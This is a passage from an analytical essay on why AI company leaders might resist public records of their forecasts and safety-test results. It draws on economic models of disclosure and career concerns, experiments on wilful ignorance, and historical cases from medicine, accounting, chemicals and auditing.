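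A leader who already suspects that a test would show bad results has even more reason not to run it. Outsiders can work this out, so they will treat a refusal to test as a bad sign unless the company has a plausible excuse, such as that the test is very expensive or that no expert trusts it. In dangerous-capability testing such excuses are often true, so companies with something to hide can use them too.

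These calculations require only that a company wants to look good to customers, investors or governments. We would therefore expect hidden results and missing tests whether or not its leaders were protecting themselves from blame.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unraveling also depends on outsiders being suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with pairs of volunteers. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. If the sender showed nothing, the receiver had to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have shown every number above 1, and receivers would have taken silence to mean a 1.

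Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, as expected, but the unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high when they saw no number. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain more from silence withheld more. Everyone in the experiment knew that the sender had the number, so Dye's explanation can't account for the result. Policymakers should help customers understand silence, according to a column on the economics website VoxEU about the experiment.

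Jin and colleagues write that receivers were too credulous "in the absence of repeated feedback". People who repeatedly find out what was withheld may learn to distrust silence. Outsiders who follow AI companies get little such feedback, since an unpublished test result may never come out. But suspicion is part of the job for journalists and safety researchers, so they may need less practice than a volunteer who is new to the game.

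### Leaders with careers to protect

The claim about AI developers concerns the reputations of particular people. In work that first appeared in 1982, Bengt Holmström modelled how a manager behaves when future pay depends on employers' opinion of the manager's ability. Employers judge ability from results, which also depend on effort and luck, so the manager works hard to look able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but the manager has to keep working hard because they would take poorer results as a sign of low ability.

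The pressure fades as a record builds up. Suppose employers start out as uncertain about a manager's ability as about the luck in any one year. They should then move their estimate halfway towards the first year's result, a third of the way towards the second's and a quarter of the way towards the third's. On this reasoning, a newly appointed chief executive has more to fear from one public forecast than a founder whose abilities everyone already knows. But even the founders of AI companies have little record of the skills that matter most here, such as judging in advance how dangerous a model will be.

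Holmström also showed that a risk-averse manager may turn down a worthwhile project merely because its outcome would reveal the manager's ability. On average, the outcome will neither raise nor lower the manager's reputation, but the manager dislikes the uncertainty. A public forecast log carries the same risk, so a leader could expect to forecast as well as anyone else and still prefer that nobody scored the forecasts. This is perhaps the most sympathetic version of the claim about AI developers.

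A leader can also protect their reputation by doing what everyone else does. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled two managers who make the same kind of decision one after the other. In a simplified version, half of all managers are able and see the truth, the others see the equivalent of a coin toss, and nobody knows which kind any manager is. If two managers disagree, at least one of them can't be able. So before anyone knows the outcome, disagreeing with the first manager lowers the estimated chance that the second is able from 50 to 33 per cent, while agreeing raises it to 60 per cent. The second manager therefore does better by copying the first and ignoring their own evidence. In the original model, even able managers can by chance receive misleading evidence, and they all receive the same evidence, so a mistake that everyone made damages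 a reputation less than a mistake made alone.

The twelve safety frameworks that METR compared have a good deal in common. Herding could have produced the similarities, but so could the shared text that the companies signed in Seoul, or sensible borrowing. Herding also makes it harder to tell whether a company is motivated by competition or by fear of blame. If Larkmoor brought back a pause commitment once its rivals had made one too, it might have been worried about competition, or its leader might have feared blame and felt safer making a promise that others had also made. A forecast log would separate the two motives better because it takes so little effort to keep.

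### When watching decisions makes them worse

Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about an employee never hurts an employer that can write a contract rewarding whatever it observes. Career concerns are different because no contract specifies the reward. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found that it can then matter a great deal whether the employer observes results or decisions.

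Prat's abstract numerical example fits Larkmoor well. Half of its new models are dangerous, and its chief scientist has to say which. A capable scientist recognises every dangerous model, but gets no clear signal from a safe one and has to guess. A less capable scientist guesses every time. The chief scientist is equally likely to be either kind, and neither the board nor the scientist knows which.

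Suppose first that the board learns only whether each call was right. The scientist can then do no better than to report honestly. The calls are right five times in eight, and each right call raises the board's belief that the scientist is capable from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose the board also sees the call itself. If it expected honest reports, it would form these beliefs about the chance that the scientist is capable:

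| | The model was dangerous | The model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist called it dangerous | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Scientist called it safe | 0 | 1/2 |

The scientist never looks worse for calling a model dangerous than for calling it safe, and sometimes looks much better. So the scientist calls every model dangerous, whatever the evidence. The calls are now right only half the time, and the board learns nothing about the scientist from them.

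In this example the scientist leans towards caution because spotting danger is a sign of talent. By the same reasoning, at a company where people most admire whoever foresaw rapid progress, forecasts would lean towards rapid progress.

The result depends on how much better a capable scientist is at recognising dangerous models than safe ones. If a capable scientist could also recognise at least three-quarters of the safe models, scientists would still report honestly and the board would be better off seeing their calls. The result also depends on whether the board finds out which calls were right. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat wrote, and someone whose mistakes never come to light has little to fear. Prat therefore expected organisations to keep decisions confidential until their consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law,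 gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

This gives developers a reasonable objection to publishing forecasts as soon as they make them, especially forecasts of catastrophe, which may take decades to settle. The objection is only to the timing, so Larkmoor could meet it by publishing each forecast once its outcome is known.

Prat's example of resistance to cheap disclosure was the American mutual fund industry. At the time, funds had to show investors their holdings only every six months, and they could change them just before the date to look better. Posting holdings online more often would have cost almost nothing, yet the industry strongly resisted. Funds reasonably worried that rivals would copy their trades, but the regulator proposed allowing a delay, usually of sixty days, which it judged long enough to prevent copying.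 If a company rejects even a delayed record, we have to look for a reason other than protecting secrets from rivals.

Evidence for the model is thin. Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds earned less than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds closely and discussed strategy with their managers. This is consistent with close monitoring encouraging conformity, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. The model also assumes that the expert cares only about looking capable. A chief scientist who is frightened of a dangerous AI system has a strong reason to report honestly, whatever the board thinks.

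### Judging people by results or by reasoning

Psychologists have tested how accountability affects judgement, typically by telling some volunteers that they will have to justify their answers to someone afterwards and letting others answer anonymously. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability could make thinking better, worse or no different. People who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards them. People who learned that they were accountable only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already said. People thought hardest and most self-critically when they knew in advance that they would face an audience whose views they didn't know, and which was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask.

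The review also distinguished outcome accountability, in which others judge a person by results, from process accountability, in which they judge how well the person made the decision. In several experiments, people who expected others to judge them by results became more attached to failing projects, while those who expected to explain their reasoning weighed the alternatives more evenly. These findings give some support to a leader who objects to a record of successes and failures, but not to one who objects to recording the reasons for a decision. They also suggest that the best time to start such a record is before the leader has taken a public position.

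A later experiment by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) weakened the case against judging people by results. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or to none, for a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for process were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. Unlike most volunteers in the older studies, these forecasters had months of results to learn from. An AI company's leaders could learn in a similar way from forecasts about next year's models, but not from forecasts about whether superintelligence will be safe.

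### Choosing not to know

In the disclosure models, a company avoids a test because of what outsiders might conclude. People also avoid information when no outsider is likely to find out. The standard experiment comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. A volunteer chooses between option A, which pays the volunteer $6, and option B, which pays $5. In one version of the game, another participant gets $1 under A and $5 under B, so the volunteer can be fair by giving up a dollar. In the other version, the other participant's amounts are reversed, so A is better for both. The volunteer doesn't know which version they are playing but can find out for free by clicking a button.

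Forty-four per cent of these volunteers never clicked. The group chose less generously than a comparison group that knew the payoffs from the start. Dana and colleagues concluded that many of the fair choices in the comparison group came from a dislike of appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others". Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the findings in a double-blind version, which was meant to stop the experimenters linking a choice to a person. So a leader might avoid a test result partly to keep a clear conscience, even if no outsider could ever trace it.

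Later studies have mostly supported the finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, 20 to 40 per cent of participants in some of the experiments said they would pay to stay ignorant, which is hard to explain by laziness.

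A newer review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), gives a more cautious estimate of the size of the effect. Across 14 published articles that used the original game, it found a pooled ignorance rate of 45 per cent, with individual articles ranging from 16 to 73 per cent. Fewer people stayed ignorant when being fair cost little, and more did so under time pressure. Some studies, including one of Norwegians, found no effect. Part of the ignorance was probably inattention. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) found that labelling the selfish choice as corruption made no difference, but asking people what they thought others would do sharply reduced ignorance.

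The most useful of these experiments for designing safety policy is about defaults. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that 45 per cent of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs. The figure fell to 25 per cent when they had to choose whether to see the payoffs, and to 3 per cent when they would see them unless they chose not to. Ignorance seems to be a much better excuse when it comes from doing nothing. A framework under which Larkmoor tests every model, unless a named executive signs a decision to skip the test, would remove that excuse. It would also create a legible record of the refusal, so a leader who fears blame is likely to dislike the rule even though it leaves them free to skip any test.

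### From paid volunteers to executives

Executives at AI companies could be more or less likely than these volunteers to choose ignorance. Delaying a model might cost a company far more than the dollar a volunteer gives up to be fair, which makes ignorance more tempting. But an executive may have a legal duty to know, a board that asks questions, and colleagues who will remember a refusal to test. The company also needs to know what its models can do to sell them, so its leaders can't ignore test results in general and would have to avoid particular results about harm.

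Volunteers in most of these games also decide alone. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper on such experiments, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. A company whose staff mostly agree that its models are safe might therefore avoid awkward evidence more thoroughly than any individual would. But it might also employ a few people whose job is to look for such evidence.

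Some evidence suggests that people also choose ignorance outside laboratory games. Epperson and Gerster's *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* combined a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens and found that ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid the evidence responded strongly when they received it, but the change in what they ate disappeared within two weeks. Deciding whether to release a model is very different from choosing lunch, but if executives respond similarly, showing them an alarming test result once may have little lasting effect.

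We also can't apply the 40 per cent figure to boardrooms. Grossman and Hua report that small changes in the wording of pilot studies had outsized effects on how many people looked at the information, and a boardroom differs from a laboratory by much more than wording. The experiments also test whether people avoid learning about harm to someone else, which is slightly different from the claim that leaders of AI developers resist a record of their own errors. A closer test would ask experienced managers to make forecasts, and let them pay a small sum to keep a stranger from seeing the results. If managers paid much more often when the record carried their names than when it carried only their company's, competition and secrecy would be poor explanations.

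## Historical cases from medicine: surgeons, hospitals and drug trials

Over the past century, doctors have often had to decide whether to let strangers see a record of their own failures. In some cases, researchers have measured what happened to the patients afterwards.

### Codman's end results

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, wanted every hospital to follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if not, why. A card for each patient would record the symptoms, the diagnosis that guided treatment, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, managers and doctors would trace each failure to the surgeon, the hospital's organisation, the disease or the patient's circumstances.

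In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, the reformer Codman (1918) gave several reasons why hospitals weren't already analyzing their surgeons' results. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would welcome a comparison. The analysis would also be slow and troublesome, and neither trustees nor the public would pay for it.

In 1911, Codman opened a private hospital with about a dozen beds, and later published a summary of all 337 cases from its first five years. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a British review of an earlier edition, described his hospital as the only one known to have published the result of every case. Codman marked his errors with codes in the margin. He listed 14 cases under lack of skill, 12 under lack of judgement and 25 operations with minor faults in wound healing. Most of these errors did little harm, and he concluded that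 the hospital needed "not more skill, but more patients". He admitted that readers had only his word for what he reported.

Five of Codman's patients died in the hospital. By his account, all five were suffering unbearably and had little chance of surviving surgery, but he still counted the deaths as errors of judgement "because they resulted in failure". A surgeon who took that rule seriously would stop operating on desperate patients. Codman drew up a list of conditions he no longer wanted to treat, including advanced cancer, epilepsy and diabetes, and planned to send such patients to specialists who could show better results. Referring them may well have been good for the patients, but it would also have improved his figures.

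Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, recounts that Codman resigned from Massachusetts General in 1914 to protest promotion by seniority. The day he learned that the hospital had accepted his resignation, he applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results over ten years had been better than its other surgeons'. The following January, he chaired a meeting on hospital efficiency and unveiled a cartoon the size of a bedsheet. It showed the rich patients of Boston as an ostrich with its head in the sand, laying golden eggs for the doctors, while the hospital's trustees wondered whether it would stop laying if they told it the truth.

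Codman lost the chairmanship of the local surgical society and his teaching post at Harvard. Other doctors sent him fewer patients, and his income fell by nearly 40 per cent over the next year, according to Proto (2015), a magazine linked to Massachusetts General. He had also sent his first two years of results to hospitals across the country and asked for theirs in return, but none sent any.

The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, had meanwhile put Codman in charge of a committee on hospital standards. The standards the College issued in 1917 required hospitals to have a qualified medical staff, regular meetings to review cases, written records and a laboratory. They did not require anyone to count how many patients got better. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Century Old QI Lessons* (2014), only about 12 per cent of nearly 700 hospitals met even these standards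 at the first inspection, and the College burned the results in the basement of a New York hotel. By 1931, half of hospitals met the standards. The programme eventually grew into the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals today. Hospitals accepted inspection of their staffing and paperwork long before they accepted comparison of their results, much as we would expect from Power's account of auditing.

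Blame avoidance explains fairly well why the other hospitals stayed silent and why the results were burned. But the trustees in Codman's cartoon worry about money, and Massachusetts General didn't reject record-keeping itself. Before the First World War interrupted the work, Codman reported that the hospital was keeping end result cards and that its follow-up system was "flourishing". The hospital objected more strongly to Codman, who had insulted it in public, and perhaps to using the cards to decide promotions, than to keeping the cards.

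Codman's opponents could also have objected, on good technical grounds, that he claimed better results than his colleagues without adjusting for how sick anyone's patients were. According to Donabedian, such an adjustment didn't occur to Codman, perhaps because he judged each case individually.

### Death rates for nearly 6,000 hospitals

That objection dominated the argument seventy years later. In March 1986, the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the Medicare insurance programme for elderly and disabled Americans, named some hospitals with unusually high or low death rates. Its statisticians had not finished adjusting the figures. Senior officials soon conceded that the information wasn't ready for the public, but according to Klein's article for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, the hospitals kept objecting.

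The agency tried again in December 1987, with seven volumes covering about 10 million admissions to nearly 6,000 hospitals. For each hospital, it gave the percentage of Medicare patients who had died within 30 days of admission and the range it predicted from their age, sex, illnesses and previous admissions. This time, hospitals saw their figures in advance, and about 45 per cent wrote comments for publication. The president of the American Hospital Association still said the statistics were of no use to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Issues Data About Hospitals’ Death Rates* (1987).

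Some of the hospitals' explanations did little to help them. At Mesquite Physicians Hospital in Texas, the agency predicted 36 to 68 deaths among 324 patients and counted 100. D Magazine reported the hospital's reply that three of those deaths had happened elsewhere and that one patient counted as dead seemed to be alive. Removing all four would still leave 96 deaths, well above the predicted range.

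Even hospitals with good figures objected. Eight of the 22 hospitals run by the Kaiser Foundation had lower death rates than predicted for acute heart disease, yet Kaiser's director of special studies thought the data was "probably of very limited value". Kaiser asked for more data so that it could check the figures, and the agency refused. In a national survey, hospital leaders took an extremely negative view of the data's accuracy and usefulness whether their own hospital's death rate was high, average or low. If they had objected only to hide poor results, leaders of hospitals with low death rates should have been much happier with the data. Those leaders may still have feared the next year's figures, since a hospital can easily move from a good year to a bad one by chance.

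The agency was also cautious. It published no national or state averages, which would have made comparison easier, and one of its medical officers attributed the omissions to "political sensitivities". It also calculated the predicted ranges using a method that placed only 146 hospitals above them, whereas another accepted method would have placed about 660 there.

The releases, which critics had called unfair, stopped after 1992. *Death and reputation* (Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard, 1997) found that they had only a very small effect on the number of patients hospitals treated. Fear of losing patients to competitors therefore turned out to be a poor reason for resisting the releases, though hospitals couldn't have known that in 1986.

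### How risk adjustment works

Risk adjustment compares the number of deaths at a hospital with the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. Suppose that 2 per cent of a state's low-risk patients and 10 per cent of its high-risk patients die, for an overall death rate of 4 per cent. Two invented hospitals, North and South, each treat 200 patients.

| | North | South |
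|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 100 | 175 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 25 |
| Expected deaths | 2 + 10 = 12 | 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 |
| Actual deaths | 9 | 8 |
| Unadjusted death rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate (that ratio × 4%) | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Once we account for differences between their patients, South goes from looking slightly better than North to looking much worse. But both hospitals' results could be due to luck. In about 19 years out of 20, an average hospital would have between 6 and 18 deaths with North's patients, and between about 2 and 10 with South's.

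The adjustment also depends on sorting patients correctly. If North's high-risk patients were healthier than most people in that category, with a true risk of 6 per cent, we should have expected only 8 deaths there, and 9 would be slightly worse than average.

The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the US agency that analysed hospital death rates, sorted patients into 17 groups by diagnosis, but patients in the same group could have very different risks of dying. *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988), by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that even after HCFA had revised the groups, one for severe acute heart disease combined diagnoses with death rates from 9.9 to 79.2 per cent. A hospital that took more of the deadliest cases in a group would look worse than it was. The GAO also said that HCFA's studies would produce only tentative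 evidence on whether the hospitals with high death rates were the ones with confirmed problems in their care.

More detailed data didn't settle which hospitals had unusual death rates. In *Judging hospitals by severity-adjusted mortality rates*, Ash, Shwartz and colleagues applied ten measures of severity to the same 11,880 heart attack patients at 100 hospitals. Thirty-two of the hospitals had unusual death rates according to some measures but not others.

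The hospitals were therefore right that a reader couldn't safely rank them on these figures. But the faults justified better adjustment and wider margins of error more than stopping publication, and the auditors, who had no hospital to protect, recommended improvements. The government eventually resumed publishing on a smaller scale. It posted death rates only for heart attack and heart failure on its Hospital Compare website, as California Healthline's *Federal Agency Posts Hospitals’ Cardiac Death Rates Online* reported.

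### Report cards for heart surgeons

In 1989, New York State began collecting much more data about each patient for a single operation, coronary bypass surgery. It published risk-adjusted death rates for hospitals the following year. The health department wanted to keep the rates for individual surgeons private, but the newspaper Newsday sued for them and won in 1991, after which patients could look up a surgeon by name.

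*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell by only about half as much, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent, because hospitals reported sicker patients each year. The patients may really have been sicker, but hospitals also had a reason to record every ailment they could find, since each one raised the expected number of deaths. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) showed that reports of some risk factors, such as chronic lung disease, rose suspiciously fast after the programme began.

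Surgeons could also improve their rates by choosing their patients, much as law schools gamed their ranking. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon of exactly average skill operates on the same mix of patients as North, so 12 die and the adjusted rate is 4 per cent. Half of the high-risk patients have a 5 per cent chance of dying and half have a 15 per cent chance. The surgeon can tell the two groups apart, but the state's data don't distinguish them. If the surgeon turns away the sicker half and replaces them with patients like those in the other half, about 7 will die. The formula still predicts 12 deaths, so the adjusted rate falls to 2.3 per cent, although the surgeon is no more skilled.

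Neighbouring Pennsylvania published similar reports. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63 per cent of heart surgeons there said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

To find out whether this harmed anyone, a researcher has to include the patients whom surgeons turned away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) does this by using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. It compares changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards. After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to reach hospitals suited to difficult cases. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes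 got worse, especially for the sicker patients.

Hannan and colleagues counted only people who had the operation, so both studies can be right. Surgical care may have improved while some patients who needed surgery never got it. But Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years, and their comparison assumes that nothing else changed in those two states at the time.

Surgeons who warned that public reports would discourage colleagues from taking hard cases were therefore at least partly right, though surgeons themselves made the warning come true. Their behaviour fits blame avoidance better than the other explanations. A surgeon is blamed personally when a high-risk patient dies after an operation, but few people will connect a death on a medical ward with the surgeon who declined to operate. Money can't easily explain turning away paying patients, unless surgeons expected a bad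 score to drive away many more.

Surgeons also responded to their scores by improving. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) studied bypass surgeons in Pennsylvania, who already knew how many of their own patients had died but not how they compared with other surgeons after risk adjustment. Kolstad estimated that learning how they compared led to about four times as much improvement as the incentive to attract patients. The surgeons may have been motivated by private pride or a wish to look good to colleagues. In either case, professionals seem to care about their personal records well beyond the effect on their income, which makes it more believable that leaders of AI companies would resist such records, but also that they would learn from them.

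If surgeons improved mainly because they learned how they compared with their peers, private scores might keep some of the benefit, as the American nuclear industry hoped when it rated its plants confidentially. But surgeons in Pennsylvania knew their scores were public, so we can't infer from Kolstad's result how they would have responded to private ones.

### Declaring the outcome before the trial

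Researchers running a drug trial may be tempted to choose the measure of success after seeing the results. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, artery width and many other outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant benefit on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Reporting only that measure misleads readers about the drug, even if the reported result is accurate.

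A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American register where researchers declare their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had.

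| Result for the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit on their main outcome fell from 57 to 8 per cent. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials might have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

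Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to compare the drug with a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have made good results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become much more involved in designing the trials. Because registration began for all the trials at the same point, the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall.

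Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 of them across medicine and found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33, or 28 per cent. That is well below the earlier rate for heart trials but well above the later rate of 2 out of 25, which may therefore have been partly bad luck.

Drug companies objected to trial registration mainly because rivals could learn from it. In the mid-2000s, when the World Health Organization drew up a standard list of 20 items to register, companies asked to delay publication of five, including the main outcome. Their concern was reasonable, since a trial's design can reveal what a company thinks its drug does. Delayed publication would address it, as it would for forecasts, and a dated entry in the register would still stop anyone from changing the outcome unnoticed.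 Before running a dangerous-capability test, AI developers could likewise deposit, for later publication, the result that would count as crossing a threshold.

Compulsory registration and reporting have worked only partly. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, with possible fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all, and regulators had not yet fined anyone. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25.

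DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to report trial results on time. If competition or secrecy were the main reason for missing results, we would expect the opposite. Drug companies have staff whose job is to deal with regulators, while a university researcher may have moved on to the next grant, so many results probably go unreported through neglect. Others could still be missing because a sponsor was embarrassed by a failed trial. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to recover the missing results and see whether they were worse than the posted ones.

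## Historical cases from finance, chemicals, aviation and nuclear power

Companies in finance, chemicals, aviation and nuclear power now accept records that many of them once opposed or did without. Most got something in return, usually an assurance that the public would see only part of the record.

### The cost of stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price the company sets now. Under American accounting rules before the mid-1990s, a typical option counted as an expense only if the shares were already worth more than that price when the company granted the option. Companies therefore set the price equal to the share price on the day of the grant and recorded no expense.

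Suppose a company makes $100 million a year before counting stock options, and grants options worth $40 million that employees earn over four years. Ignoring tax, it reports a profit of $100 million under the old rules, or $90 million if it counts the options as an expense. It has the same amount of cash either way.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards, took up the question of how companies should account for stock options in 1984. In a 1994 letter, FASB recalled that the major accounting firms and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked it to. In June 1993, it published a draft rule that would have made companies deduct the cost of options from profits. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* describes a protest rally in Silicon Valley, a joint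 letter of concern from the six largest accounting firms, and a nearly unanimous Senate resolution urging FASB to stop. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the rule but advised FASB not to risk its own future over it. In October 1995, FASB settled for making companies disclose the value of their options, which they could do in a note to the accounts.

After that, anyone who read the notes could subtract the cost of options from reported profit, so secrecy can't explain why companies kept resisting the expense. They had a serious technical objection, which was that the usual formulas for pricing traded options fit employee options badly because employees can't sell them. But this objection applied equally to the figure in the notes. More likely, companies feared that a lower reported profit would reduce their share price, and executives who held many options would have shared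 that fear. The dispute supports the idea that companies resist making a number prominent even when doing so costs little. It is weak evidence about hiding errors, because companies granted options deliberately and many were proud of it.

FASB tried again after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. Its chairman, Robert Herz, said that investors and analysts had complained about companies leaving out the expense of stock options, according to Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate*. Opponents again turned to Congress, where a bill would have blocked any new rule during a three-year study. CFO magazine reported that board members involved in the earlier retreat regretted it. This time FASB did not retreat, and its revised standard of December 2004 made the expense compulsory. It conceded some details, including dropping a method that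 would have made many companies track each award of options separately.

The main proposal had hardly changed in ten years, so the scandals probably made the difference. But companies had also spent years calculating the figure for their notes by then, so they could no longer easily claim it was impossible to calculate.

### Inspecting companies and their auditors

The same scandals led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls (the procedures that keep its accounts accurate) and requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Companies complained mainly about the expense, which is proportionally greater for small companies. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from the auditor's check, but their managers still had to make the assessment and their chief executives had to certify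 the accounts personally.

If executives had opposed the act mainly because they feared blame, we would expect them to have fought hardest against signing, since a signature costs almost nothing and identifies exactly who is responsible. The exemption they won fits a concern about cost better, although it may only reflect what Congress was willing to give them.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Its inspectors report publicly on individual audits in which they found serious faults. They also criticise the firm's quality control, such as how it supervises staff. The PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that these criticisms become public only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

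This gives a firm a strong reason to fix its problems, but outsiders can't tell a firm that never had a problem from one that had a serious problem and fixed it in time. The board's early members also kept more private than the law required. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a later board member, they decided to report only some kinds of fault and not to name the companies whose audits had gone wrong. An investor could therefore learn that a firm had done a poor audit, but not whose accounts were in doubt.

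The process can also take much longer than the 12-month deadline. In February 2025, the board published criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from its 2021 inspections. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* attributes such delays partly to negotiations over whether a firm has done enough. The board had found quality control problems at both firms for the fourth time in a row, so the threat of publication evidently hadn't made them fix everything.

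More recent inspection results look much better. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reported that inspectors found serious faults in 10 of the 29 BDO USA audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 18 of 30 the year before. Results at the four largest firms improved too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asked whether the firms had really improved or whether political pressure had made the inspectors more lenient. The board had come under attack in Washington, and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, had recommended abolishing it. The article calls any answer speculative because the board works in private. Confidentiality meant to protect the audit firms therefore also makes it hard for outsiders to check the inspectors.

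### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. By the end of the decade, the American industry's trade association had made its members join a programme called Responsible Care. It included more than a hundred management practices but no targets for pollution. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but not by any set amount. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association.

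King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members then cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, in four steps:

1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
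2. They estimated how much a plant of the same size, in the same line of business, would normally emit that year.
3. They averaged the differences between actual and expected emissions across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

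Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The gap was not statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The safest reading is that membership didn't speed up improvement, though it's unclear whether it slowed improvement down.

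King and Lenox suggested that the programme gave companies a smokescreen. A polluter could join, point to its membership after an accident and do little else, because outsiders couldn't see its self-assessments and the association had never expelled anyone. The chief executive signed each assessment, but only the association could see who had signed. Outsiders could check the companies only because a separate law made plants report their toxic emissions to the government.

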